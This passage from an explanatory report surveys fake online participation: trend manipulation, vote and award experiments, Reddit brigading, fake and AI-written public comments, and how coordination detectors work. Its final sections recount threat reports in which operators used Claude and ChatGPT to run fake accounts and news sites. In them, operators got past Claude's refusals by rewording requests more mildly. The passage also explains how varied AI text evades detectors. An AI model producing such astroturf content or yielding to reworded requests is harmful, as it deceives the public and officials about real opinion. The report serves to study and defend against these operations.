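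The researchers then searched an archive of 1% of all tweets for the same pattern of nonsense and deletion. They found 19,485 different slogans that had trended with this kind of help between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had taken part. In the summer of 2019, they recorded Turkey's list of trends every five minutes. On average, 47.5% of the slogans that reached the top five each day had been pushed this way. The share peaked at 68.4% four days before the rerun of an election in Istanbul.

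Elmas and colleagues found that false tweets had created the trend from nothing in at least 90% of the cases they could time. Attacked slogans typically reached the trending list in about five minutes, compared with about an hour for others. Once in the top ten, they stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for others. The researchers estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded, but this is probably too high because a failed attack that used few accounts might not leave enough traces in a 1% sample to be detected.

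A slogan counted as a success if it reached the trending list, but the public's reaction varied greatly. Well-known users adopted one slogan, which supported a candidate in the Istanbul election, and it spread widely. A café advertisement also trended, but apparently only the false accounts ever mentioned it. A third slogan, "Syrians Get Out!", attracted a lot of attention, most of it hostile to the slogan. Academics later cited it as an expression of public feeling, without knowing that a network of false accounts had made it trend.

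About a third of the slogans from 2019 were illicit advertisements, mostly for betting sites. But 1,219 of the 6,566 were appeals to the government, the type most similar to the clinic campaign. Food engineers and teachers asked for jobs, for instance, and prisoners' supporters asked for pardons. These customers may well have had thousands of real supporters. The sellers didn't care whether they did, and the same groups of accounts promoted slogans for rival political parties.

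The researchers looked for the same pattern in other countries and found no case they could be sure of. Their results describe one local market, built around a specific flaw in Twitter's software. They reported the flaw to Twitter in 2019 and 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

### Weak effects in newer studies

Much of the research on coordinated accounts only detects them. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) examines how much those accounts achieved. It uses 11 million tweets from the month before the United Kingdom's general election in December 2019 and reconstructs how individual tweets passed from one user to the next.

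For each of 4,116 such chains, the researchers counted the ordinary users who had apparently picked up the tweet directly from a coordinated account. They compared this count with the highest that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best possible positions in the chain. In the larger chains, the coordinated accounts often managed only about 10% of that maximum. The researchers had identified these accounts by their unusually similar behaviour, so they may have included party members campaigning openly under their own names.

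State-backed operations looked stronger. Di Marco and colleagues also studied networks of accounts that Twitter had removed and linked to governments. They simulated how far a message would spread if each link between users had a 30% chance of passing it on, and compared the operators' accounts with the most central accounts in each network. The operators' accounts spread the message further in most of the Iranian networks and in one from Ecuador, but those from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. The simulation shows that some operators had put themselves in good positions to spread messages, but it doesn't measure how many people they reached.

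A field experiment on Reddit also found little effect, though it tested a different kind of false signal. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users awards, which are paid badges that appear under a post or comment. Half of the awards came from accounts that looked human and half from accounts that said they were bots. Each award came with a short message that praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. There were nine groups of about 270 users each, including a control group that got nothing. The experiment ran from April 2025 to January 2026.

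The awards didn't make people post more over the next 12 hours, and users who won a bot's lottery posted slightly less than the control group. Users praised for their moral integrity by a human-looking account got more votes on what they wrote next, but this effect disappears after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The clearest result was that many recipients wrote back to say thank you, far more often when the giver looked human.

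An earlier Reddit experiment, which used anonymous awards and larger groups, found that awards did encourage people to post. Oda and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Their groups may have been too small to detect a weak effect. Reddit had also scrapped its old awards in 2023 and later introduced a more commercial version, which users may value less. People may also have grown more cynical about signals of approval that take little effort to give as bots have spread. If so, likes and upvotes could be losing influence too, but the experiment didn't test votes, so this is speculation.

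Awards are also a poor proxy for the secretary's extra likes, because the experiment measured whether praise changes what its recipient does next, whereas false likes are meant to influence everyone else who sees the post. The results weaken the case that any small online signal will grow into a large one, but they don't contradict the vote experiments.

### What a raid does to a community

Researchers who study brigading have to find cases themselves, because nobody keeps a list of them. Reddit suits this work because its users gather in thousands of separate communities, called subreddits, and most of what they write is public.

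Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, found 137,113 links from a post in one Reddit community to a post in another between January 2014 and April 2017. People might ignore a link, or might have visited the other community anyway, so the researchers paired each linked post with an unlinked one from the same community and about the same time. They then counted comments by members of the linking community in the 12 hours before and after the link appeared.

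These comments rose 8.8-fold on the linked posts and 1.6-fold on the comparison posts. The researchers treated any rise above 1.6-fold as a sign that the link had sent people over, and 22,075 links met that threshold. They also paid crowdworkers to judge whether each post in a sample of the linking posts was hostile, then trained a program on the answers to label the rest. They identified 1,809 cases in which a hostile post had sent members into another community. In one case, a member of a conspiracy forum called the users of a documentary forum "brainwashed idiots" for rejecting his theory about the 9/11 attacks, and several members went over to leave angry comments.

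Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the attacks, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. The attacking communities tended to pick targets that discussed the same topics from a different point of view. The people who posted the hostile links were among the more active members of their community, but those who followed the links were not, and had made only 17% of their recent comments there, compared with 30% for similar members who stayed out of the attacks.

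During an attack, moderators removed about 20% of the comments under the target post, compared with less than 1% under similar posts. Most defenders had no contact with the attackers, who mostly replied to each other and focused on a handful of defenders. A raid was therefore often many people attacking a few, even when it looked like a quarrel between two communities.

In the 30 days after the conflict, the attackers became more active in the community they had raided and the defenders became less active there, a pattern Kumar and colleagues call colonisation. Visitors who arrived through a neutral link also tended to stay, but the existing members didn't withdraw. This makes it more likely that the hostility, and not just the arrival of strangers, drove members away.

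In some communities, the defenders became more active after an attack. Kumar and colleagues compared the tenth of cases where this went best with the tenth where it went worst. In the best cases, defenders had replied directly to the attackers more often and had used more angry words than the attackers did. In the worst cases, both sides had been equally angry. The researchers suggest that a fierce defence may work better than ignoring trolls, which is the usual advice.

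That advice needs care because the researchers didn't assign anyone to fight back. People who love a community may be more willing to argue for it and also more likely to stay, whatever the attackers do. The researchers also measured success only by how much the defenders posted afterwards, so a forum whose members stayed but quarrelled every day would count as a successful defence.

The study also covers only part of brigading. It can detect a raid that begins with a public link, but not one arranged by email or on a messaging app, which is how the clinic's supporters would probably organise theirs. It counts comments, so it doesn't measure how groups vote down or report a post. The program that labelled posts as hostile was wrong about one time in five when the researchers tested it, so some of the 1,809 recorded attacks were probably not attacks.

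Datta and Adar (2018), in *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, used votes instead of links to look for longer-running feuds in all public Reddit comments from 2016, about 743 million. They classed someone as at home in a community if most of their comments there had more upvotes than downvotes, and as antisocial there if most had more downvotes. When several people were at home in community A but antisocial in community B, Datta and Adar recorded a conflict from A towards B.

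The researchers found only 23,409 such people, about 2% of the 1.2 million users who had posted more than 100 comments that year. Of these, 82% behaved badly in just one community, unlike trolls as people usually picture them, who cause trouble everywhere. Nearly all had more communities that welcomed them than communities that didn't. Many of the conflicts were mutual, and communities with several targets shifted their attention among them over the year.

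Downvotes are an unreliable measure of bad behaviour, though, because a polite visitor who defends an unpopular view may get as many as a rude one. If the clinic's supporters agreed to downvote everything the blogger wrote, this method would classify the blogger, rather than the supporters, as antisocial. It also doesn't show whether anyone coordinated, since twenty people who separately go from one forum to another and annoy its members look the same in the data as twenty who planned it.

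Datta and Adar note that large communities appear in more conflicts partly because they have more members. Size may also partly explain why Kumar and colleagues found that 1% of communities started most attacks, so a moderator would need to know what share of a community's members took part before blaming all of it.

### Attention, opinion and newer feeds

Every vote experiment described here measured what people did on the site, and none asked readers whether they had changed their minds about the subject. Taylor uses "opinion change" to mean that people rated a comment more favourably, but someone can upvote a well-written comment about a clinic without caring whether the clinic closes. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), there is little research even on how a post's position in a trending feed affects what people think of that post. Testing whether position affects readers' politics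 would take a further step, such as surveying them before and after they see the feed.

Attention and agreement can also move in opposite directions, as with the slogan against Syrians. If the secretary's post reached the top of the forum, it might win over residents who had never thought about the clinic. It might equally alert people who agree with the blogger. She couldn't tell from the number of votes which had happened.

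Another problem is that the largest experiments are more than ten years old. In 2013, Reddit began letting moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments to limit bandwagon voting. This should reduce herding, but votes can still move a comment up or down while its score is hidden. In July 2014, Reddit also stopped showing separate totals of upvotes and downvotes.

Reddit's ranking no longer seems to depend only on votes and age. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of the site's main trending feed, concludes that a post's position probably reflects its age, its votes and how fast people are commenting on it. If so, a few false votes may affect a post's rank less than they did in 2013, and a burst of comments may affect it more. Angry comments might count as much as friendly ones, so supporters who flooded the blogger's post to drown it out could end up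 showing it to more people.

Platforms have also become better at spotting the accounts involved. Glenski and Weninger periodically checked their voting program in 2013 and were confident that Reddit had counted all its votes. Six months into their experiment, Oda and colleagues found that Reddit had "shadow banned" two of their human-looking accounts, meaning it hid the accounts' activity without telling the owner. The others continued to work normally.

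The older results probably apply best to small sites with simple rules, where a post rises if people vote for it and a dozen votes is a lot. The clinic's town forum is one of these sites. Researchers have studied them least, because a forum with a few hundred users doesn't have the tens of thousands of posts that these experiments needed.

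## Do mass messages sway officials?

Letters go straight to the health board members who will vote on the clinic, while a high score on the town forum would reach them only indirectly. The effect of fifty letters depends on how the board handles them. Members might read every one, a clerk might count those for and against, or a lawyer might look only for points the board has to answer. The best-documented cases come from the United States, where federal agencies must invite public comment on proposed rules and investigators have traced several large batches of fake comments.

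### What agencies read and what they count

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and let people submit "data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant material and briefly explain the final rule, and courts expect it to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue. An agency may therefore have to answer a single letter from an engineer who spots a wrong figure, but a hundred thousand letters that only ask it to drop the proposal raise no more issues than one such letter would.

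Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to read and answer comments in federal jobs, and they warn that a huge total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (Recommendation 2021-1) takes no position on how much numbers should count. It was issued in 2021 by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Richard Pierce, a senior fellow at the Conference, worried that the recommendation might still encourage the "mistaken public belief" that rulemaking is a plebiscite, in which comment totals measure public opinion and should influence the decision.

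Agencies still have to process the comments, and there are far more than there used to be. Marcum and Paine found that Regulations.gov, the website most agencies use, published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. Most proposals still attract little attention, but a few draw enormous organised responses, and this is happening more often.

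Some agencies use software to group identical or nearly identical comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may then post one letter to represent thousands of copies. By October 2026, it had received 121,798 comments on a rule about protected waters and posted 2,095, of which 47 represented mass campaigns. So a supporter who sends the EPA an unchanged template may never see it posted separately.

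Even comment totals can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could state how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. They also found a maintenance order for one Airbus model that showed 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. They can't prove that someone inflated the first number, but they can't think of another explanation.

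Journalists had been using these totals to measure public interest. Many reported that 500,000 people had commented on a 2026 proposal from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to change how the government awards grants. In July, Haddad and Marcum argued in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* that the true figure was probably closer to the 50,000 or so then posted. Their estimate was too low, as OMB eventually posted 164,654. The site removed the question on 4 September, but it still shows the old totals.

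Legislators' offices have no comparable duty to consider letters, so each can decide whether to read them, count them or send everyone the same reply. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that offices can't keep up with their mail. But unlike agencies, they have a reason to care how many people write, because those people can also vote. The clinic's health board might behave like an agency or a legislator's office. It has to judge evidence about costs and care, but its members may also worry about angry residents.

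### Whether numbers change decisions

Mass comments usually accompany lobbying, press coverage and protests, which makes their own effect hard to isolate. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord therefore treats a comment campaign as a sign of how much pressure a coalition is applying overall. In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, he says such pressure campaigns probably affect what members of Congress do. He also studied how agencies respond to comments about distributive justice, meaning who gains and who loses from a policy. Agencies were much more likely to address these concerns when commenters raised them, and more likely still when more people did.

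That is some evidence that numbers matter even where the law doesn't require officials to count. But an agency can "address" a concern by adding a paragraph to its explanation of a rule without changing the rule. Concerns that many people raise may also be more serious, or may come from groups that are pressing the agency in other ways.

These results don't show how personal letters compare with identical ones. Because of how agencies work, though, personal letters have an advantage when they contain new facts. If the father in letter 17 explains that the last bus home leaves before the next town's clinic closes, the board learns about a problem it may have missed. Forty-nine copies of his letter would add nothing about the bus, though they might persuade the board that the problem is common. A letter that only rewords the template in a warmer tone adds no information.

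Reading the comments can also reveal how many on each side came from organised campaigns. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analysed about 51,000 of the comments on the grants proposal. About 94% opposed it, and only about one in eight of those came from a form-letter campaign. Almost all the supporting comments came from organised campaigns. This doesn't make the supporters fake, because people can sincerely sign a form letter. The analysis also doesn't show how many of the apparently individual letters came from an AI tool that someone had asked to vary them.

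Legal writers disagree about what agencies should do with mass comments. A writer for the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, argues that agencies should take the public preferences in these comments more seriously, and sees the comments as proof that people want a say in government. The law review article *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the alarm about fake comments overwrought. It argues that critics misunderstand what the comment process is for, though it agrees that agencies should try to keep fakes out. A million fake form letters are mostly a nuisance if an agency uses comments only for information, but they do more damage if the agency, the press or a legislator treats the total as a poll.

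### Eighteen million fake comments

The largest known case concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't block or slow particular websites or charge them for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and received more than 22 million comments when it moved to repeal them in 2017. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published an investigation in May 2021 that found nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

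| Who produced them | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies hired for a campaign that the broadband industry funded | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified, many with addresses outside the US | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, ran the industry's campaign. It spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to its internal documents, the aim was to make it look as if repeal had "widespread grassroots support", which would give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

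This was nominally a template campaign. The group's contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters through advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, and submit comments with those supporters' consent. The contractors hired lead generators, companies that collect and sell people's contact details. According to Insurance Journal (2023), nearly all of the lead generators made up the responses.

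One of them claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identifies it as LCX Digital, a small advertising company hired by a subcontractor of the group's political consultancy. None of the 1.5 million people had agreed to anything. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online. It took most of the rest from a list it had supplied for another FCC proceeding a year earlier.

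The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. But the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. The lead generators paid the penalties. Three of them, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns. In 2023, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000, most of it from LCX and the people who ran it.

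Insurance Journal reports that lead generators from this campaign also worked on others, producing more than a million fake comments for other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to officials. Congress also received half a million fake letters about net neutrality.

The FCC repealed the rules, but that is weak evidence that the industry's comments influenced the decision. The commission was already planning the repeal, and the fake comments against it slightly outnumbered those in favour. The harm to the people whose names the companies used is clearer, because anyone who searched the public record could find them apparently supporting a policy they might have opposed.

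### Machine-written letters to legislators

Most of the 2017 comments were form letters, which software can group and staff can recognise. A language model can instead write a different letter for every name. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether state legislators would treat letters written by a language model differently from letters written by people.

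The researchers used GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave GPT-3 one letter from each side on each issue as examples, and it wrote new ones. They then sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*.

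Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied to letters written by humans and by AI models. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report that the response rates differed by just 2% overall and did not differ on three of the six issues. They conclude that legislators are potentially vulnerable to people who misuse such models.

The experiment shows that machine-written letters could pass as ordinary mail, but not that they change votes. An office that sends everyone a standard reply would treat human and machine letters alike without reading either. Each legislator also received only four or five emails on average, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when thousands arrive in a week. It compared individual letters written by people and by a machine, and didn't include identical ones.

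GPT-3 is also very old by AI standards. Today's models write much better letters, so any disadvantage from poor writing has probably shrunk or disappeared. They can also include details about the sender, such as the father's bus times, which twelve sample letters could not have supplied.

In newer work, Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested how constituents felt about standard replies, replies that AI had helped to personalise, and replies that AI had written entirely. The GovLab sums up the result as showing that AI can increase trust by making replies more personal and responsive. Researchers on a project described by the Social Science Research Council plan to study whether people become less willing to write to politicians once they know that AI may be writing much of the mail, which could reduce the number of real letters.

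### The gas-heater vote in Southern California

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules that would have put fees on gas-fired furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board normally gets a handful of comments on an item, but it got more than 20,000 opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

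A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the messages to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its website offers AI help with writing custom letters instead of the repetitive form letters such campaigns often use. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's main gas supplier. He didn't tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

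The flood of emails made the district's staff suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, who runs the agency, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

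Three out of five is alarming but is very weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the five weren't a random sample, because they chose to answer, and someone who has just discovered a letter in their name may be more likely to do so. The district said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

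The headline's claim about AI is also in doubt. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. He had earlier said that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, one message from every 25 of them would make at least 20,000 messages, so a large genuine response is possible. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial and wants a formal investigation.

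Klink said CiviClick had educated residents about costs the district had failed to explain and made it easy for them to contact the board. He described the emails as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. In a sponsored magazine article the previous August, he had given the software more credit, saying it "made the ultimate difference".

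Insiders at the district also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their decisions, and that one who voted no said some of his constituents were ready to run him out of town. But the board also faced other pressure. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it adopted the rules, and about 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about cost. The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes, and the public record doesn't show whether the emails swayed that many.

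### More cases in 2026

Another case came to light in the San Francisco Bay Area in March 2026. Members of the regional air board had received dozens of emails, apparently from constituents, asking for studies of the economic effects of the board's rules. According to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the Common Sense Coalition, a business-backed group, had sent the emails through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. Ten people named as senders said they hadn't written them. The Sierra Club (2026) published another advocacy group's call for a formal investigation, and state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to open one.

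Officials can expose this kind of fraud by replying to the messages. In North Carolina in 2025, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed writers hadn't sent them. An office that only counted its mail would have recorded two supporters. CiviClick had helped produce the pipeline campaign too.

People can fake comments without AI, however. In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a Trump administration proposal on 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) summarises the findings. The comments apparently came from five templates, and some carried dead people's names. Bloomberg tried to reach dozens of the supposed senders, and in five cases they or their relatives denied submitting anything. More than two dozen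 firms and groups that backed the proposal said they didn't know who was behind the comments.

The same month, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) cited reports that officials in several US communities were receiving large numbers of apparently fake messages against renewable energy. Many of the known cases involve energy, but this may partly reflect where reporters and environmental groups have looked.

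### Keeping fakes out without losing real people

Recommendation 2021-1 predates most of these cases, but it separates problems that people often confuse. It isn't binding on agencies.

| Kind of comment | What it means | What ACUS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Large numbers of comments, including organised identical ones | Group duplicates with software, welcome one comment with many signatures, and include every copy in the total |
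| Computer-generated | Software wrote the substance | Label or store them separately where possible, and check that a human is submitting |
| Falsely attributed | The named person didn't submit it | Let that person report it and ask the agency to remove it or make it anonymous |

The advice on mass comments would suit the clinic's supporters well. The secretary could hand in one letter with fifty signatures, and the board would learn how many people agreed without reading fifty copies.

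The other two categories fit her requests less well. If an assistant drafts letter 17, the letter counts as computer-generated, so a label would group the real father in request (c) with the invented one in request (e). The remedy for false attribution requires a real person to discover the letter and complain, so it doesn't work when the resident is invented.

ACUS recommends tests such as reCAPTCHA, which try to confirm that a website's user is human, but it doesn't recommend technology that makes people prove who they are. The secretary could pass a test like reCAPTCHA fifty times. An identity check would probably stop her. It might also put off a patient who is willing to describe an illness to the board but not to upload a passport.

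Free Press, a US group that campaigns on media policy, raised a related objection while ACUS was drafting its advice. In *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, the group and its allies warned agencies not to treat genuine mass comments like fraud. They argued that easy participation matters most for Black, Latino, Indigenous and other communities that suffer disproportionately from harmful policies. They didn't estimate how many people a stricter system would deter.

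Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information handles appeals from people whose requests for environmental information have failed. In April 2026 it stopped accepting appeals by email, leaving only its website and post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff were struggling with long AI-written submissions full of errors and irrelevant references. The web form limits the length of submissions. In internal messages, one official worried about people who aren't "tech savvy", another raised the office's legal duties on equality, and a third noted that anyone could paste AI text into the form. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, so the overlong submissions were coming from real people.

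Some US agencies may also adopt systems to screen out comments that AI appears to have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Such a filter could reject the father's letter but let through the 401(k) templates with dead people's names on them. In October 2026, ACUS asked the public for new advice on how agencies should process comments.

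Contacting a sample of senders tests consent more directly and asks nothing extra of people when they first write. The air district's attempt failed because only 3% of those it contacted replied, and its staff are now considering a more aggressive check and a secure website for comments. The clinic's health board would find this easier because it could call all fifty senders in a day or two.

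## What changes when AI agents do the posting?

A platform with hundreds of millions of accounts can't check each one the way a health board can telephone fifty letter-writers, so it looks for accounts whose behaviour is too alike to be a coincidence. AI agents weaken this method because they can give every account its own wording with almost no effort. They can also do work that used to need staff, such as deciding which posts each account should like. Finding an audience remains hard, though, and most of the AI-assisted campaigns that developers have exposed reached few real people.

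### How to find accounts that act together

Detection usually starts with a record of what each account has shared. If two accounts keep sharing the same links, hashtags or posts, software connects them, then flags clusters of connected accounts as suspicious. Other methods compare when accounts post, how they word things, or whom they follow. Supporters of the clinic would trigger all of these methods.

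| Signal | What a detector looks for | Why real clinic supporters would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared links | Accounts that repeatedly share the same items | They all link to the health board's consultation page |
| Timing | Bursts of posts within minutes or hours | The secretary's reminder goes out at seven and people act on it |
| Similar text | Identical or closely matching wording | They use her template |
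| Account network | New accounts that mostly follow and repost each other | Neighbours know each other, and some join the forum because of the closure |

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for some of these coincidences. They first gave rare items more weight than popular ones. If *n* out of *N* accounts have used a link, each use counts for ln(1 + *N*/*n*). Among 1,000 accounts, a link shared by ten counts for about 4.6, and one shared by 500 counts for about 1.1. They then scored how similar two accounts were, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same items in the same proportions.

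Their main step was to estimate how similar each pair of accounts would look by chance. They simulated equally active accounts that picked items at random, in proportion to the items' popularity. Busy accounts look alike even when they pick this way. In hashtag data from a Cuban operation, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten uses each to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. Two real pairs each scored about 0.74, but chance would produce a match that close less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

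The researchers tested several versions of the method on nine operations that Twitter had exposed. On average, the best version ranked a campaign account above an ordinary one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Results ranged from almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation to worse than guessing on one of the Iranian ones. About half of the known campaign accounts had shared too little for the method to score them. Silva and colleagues caution that the overlap left after their correction may still come from shared interests.

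An earlier study, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020), trained a program to distinguish ten state-linked campaigns from groups that coordinate openly (British MPs, members of the US Congress and academics) and from a random set of users. The program's score, which combines how many campaigns it caught with how many of its alarms were right, was 0.98 out of 1 on new activity from campaigns it was trained on. The score fell to 0.71 on campaigns left out of its training, mainly because the program raised more false alarms. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) cites this work as evidence that earlier methods couldn't separate inauthentic networks from activists and fan communities in realistic conditions.

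False alarms are a bigger problem than such scores suggest, because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag 90 fake accounts and 999 real ones. A moderator could reasonably use that list to decide which accounts to investigate, but not which to ban.

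### What cheap, varied text does to these methods

Text matching still catches people who openly paste a template, but it catches fewer operators now that a language model can write fifty different posts in about a minute. If the secretary's members all sent her draft unchanged, they might look more suspicious than one person using an AI assistant to run fifty accounts.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect operators to go further and use malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Current detectors look for improbably similar accounts, and a swarm's accounts might not be similar enough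 to detect.

Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and a crowd's judgment is useful only if its members have judged independently. A thousand agents run by one operator would repeat one judgment a thousand times. The researchers admit that such a swarm is hard to distinguish from a real grassroots movement, which also tends to act in sudden bursts. They add that personal AI tools could help people with little time or fluency take part in public life, provided the tools disclose what they are and don't impersonate anyone.

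The paper offers a forecast and proposals rather than experimental results. It recommends constant monitoring with public audits, and stronger evidence that accounts belong to separate people. But it notes that millions of people lack identity documents, that dissidents may need anonymity, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

An operator who varies the text still needs accounts, somewhere to publish and a reason to push the same message, and investigators have used all three as evidence.

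### Operations that used Claude

By early 2025, campaigns were using AI for more than writing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote the accounts' comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a given post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their content went viral, but the operator doesn't seem to have wanted it to, since the accounts mostly promoted moderate views over a long period.

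Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers nine more influence operations. In one, LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the sites' stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who didn't exist.

Claude wrote some of the articles and rewrote others from genuine reporting. The agency sometimes had it turn one story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences. Anthropic concluded that the agency was taking sides for whoever paid. Anthropic reports no refusals by Claude. The wording varied, but on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Investigators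 also found that the 70 supposedly independent newsrooms used the same hosting.

Claude did refuse parts of another job. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build an election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site. It used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Its operators could set how many artificial views a politician received, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

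Claude helped build the targeting system, the software that ran the fake accounts and the process that rewrote news for the site. It also worked on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. At several points it refused some or all of what the operator wanted. For example, it identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that evoked a psychological operation. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same thing.

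Something similar happened in a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic. Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring a radio station's staff rewarded political loyalty, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them. In both cases, the objection seems to have depended on how the operator described the task. The Malaysian platform had another advantage, since its makers presented it as a defence against disinformation and much of the work was ordinary-looking software.

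A smaller case closely resembles the clinic secretary's request (e). Someone in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The same person also used this process to advertise shops. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after being banned.

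Agents can also hold conversations. People whom Anthropic links to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist so it could copy his style. They used Claude to talk politics with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. A shared agent kept the group's instructions and lists of approved sources in its memory, so people could produce matching propaganda without writing new ones each time.

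### False participants in a real dispute

Americans have been arguing over whether new data centres for AI raise household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who joined the debate while posing as Americans. OpenAI believes they worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. The users asked ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for rising costs. Apparently fake X accounts then posted the material beside links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices.

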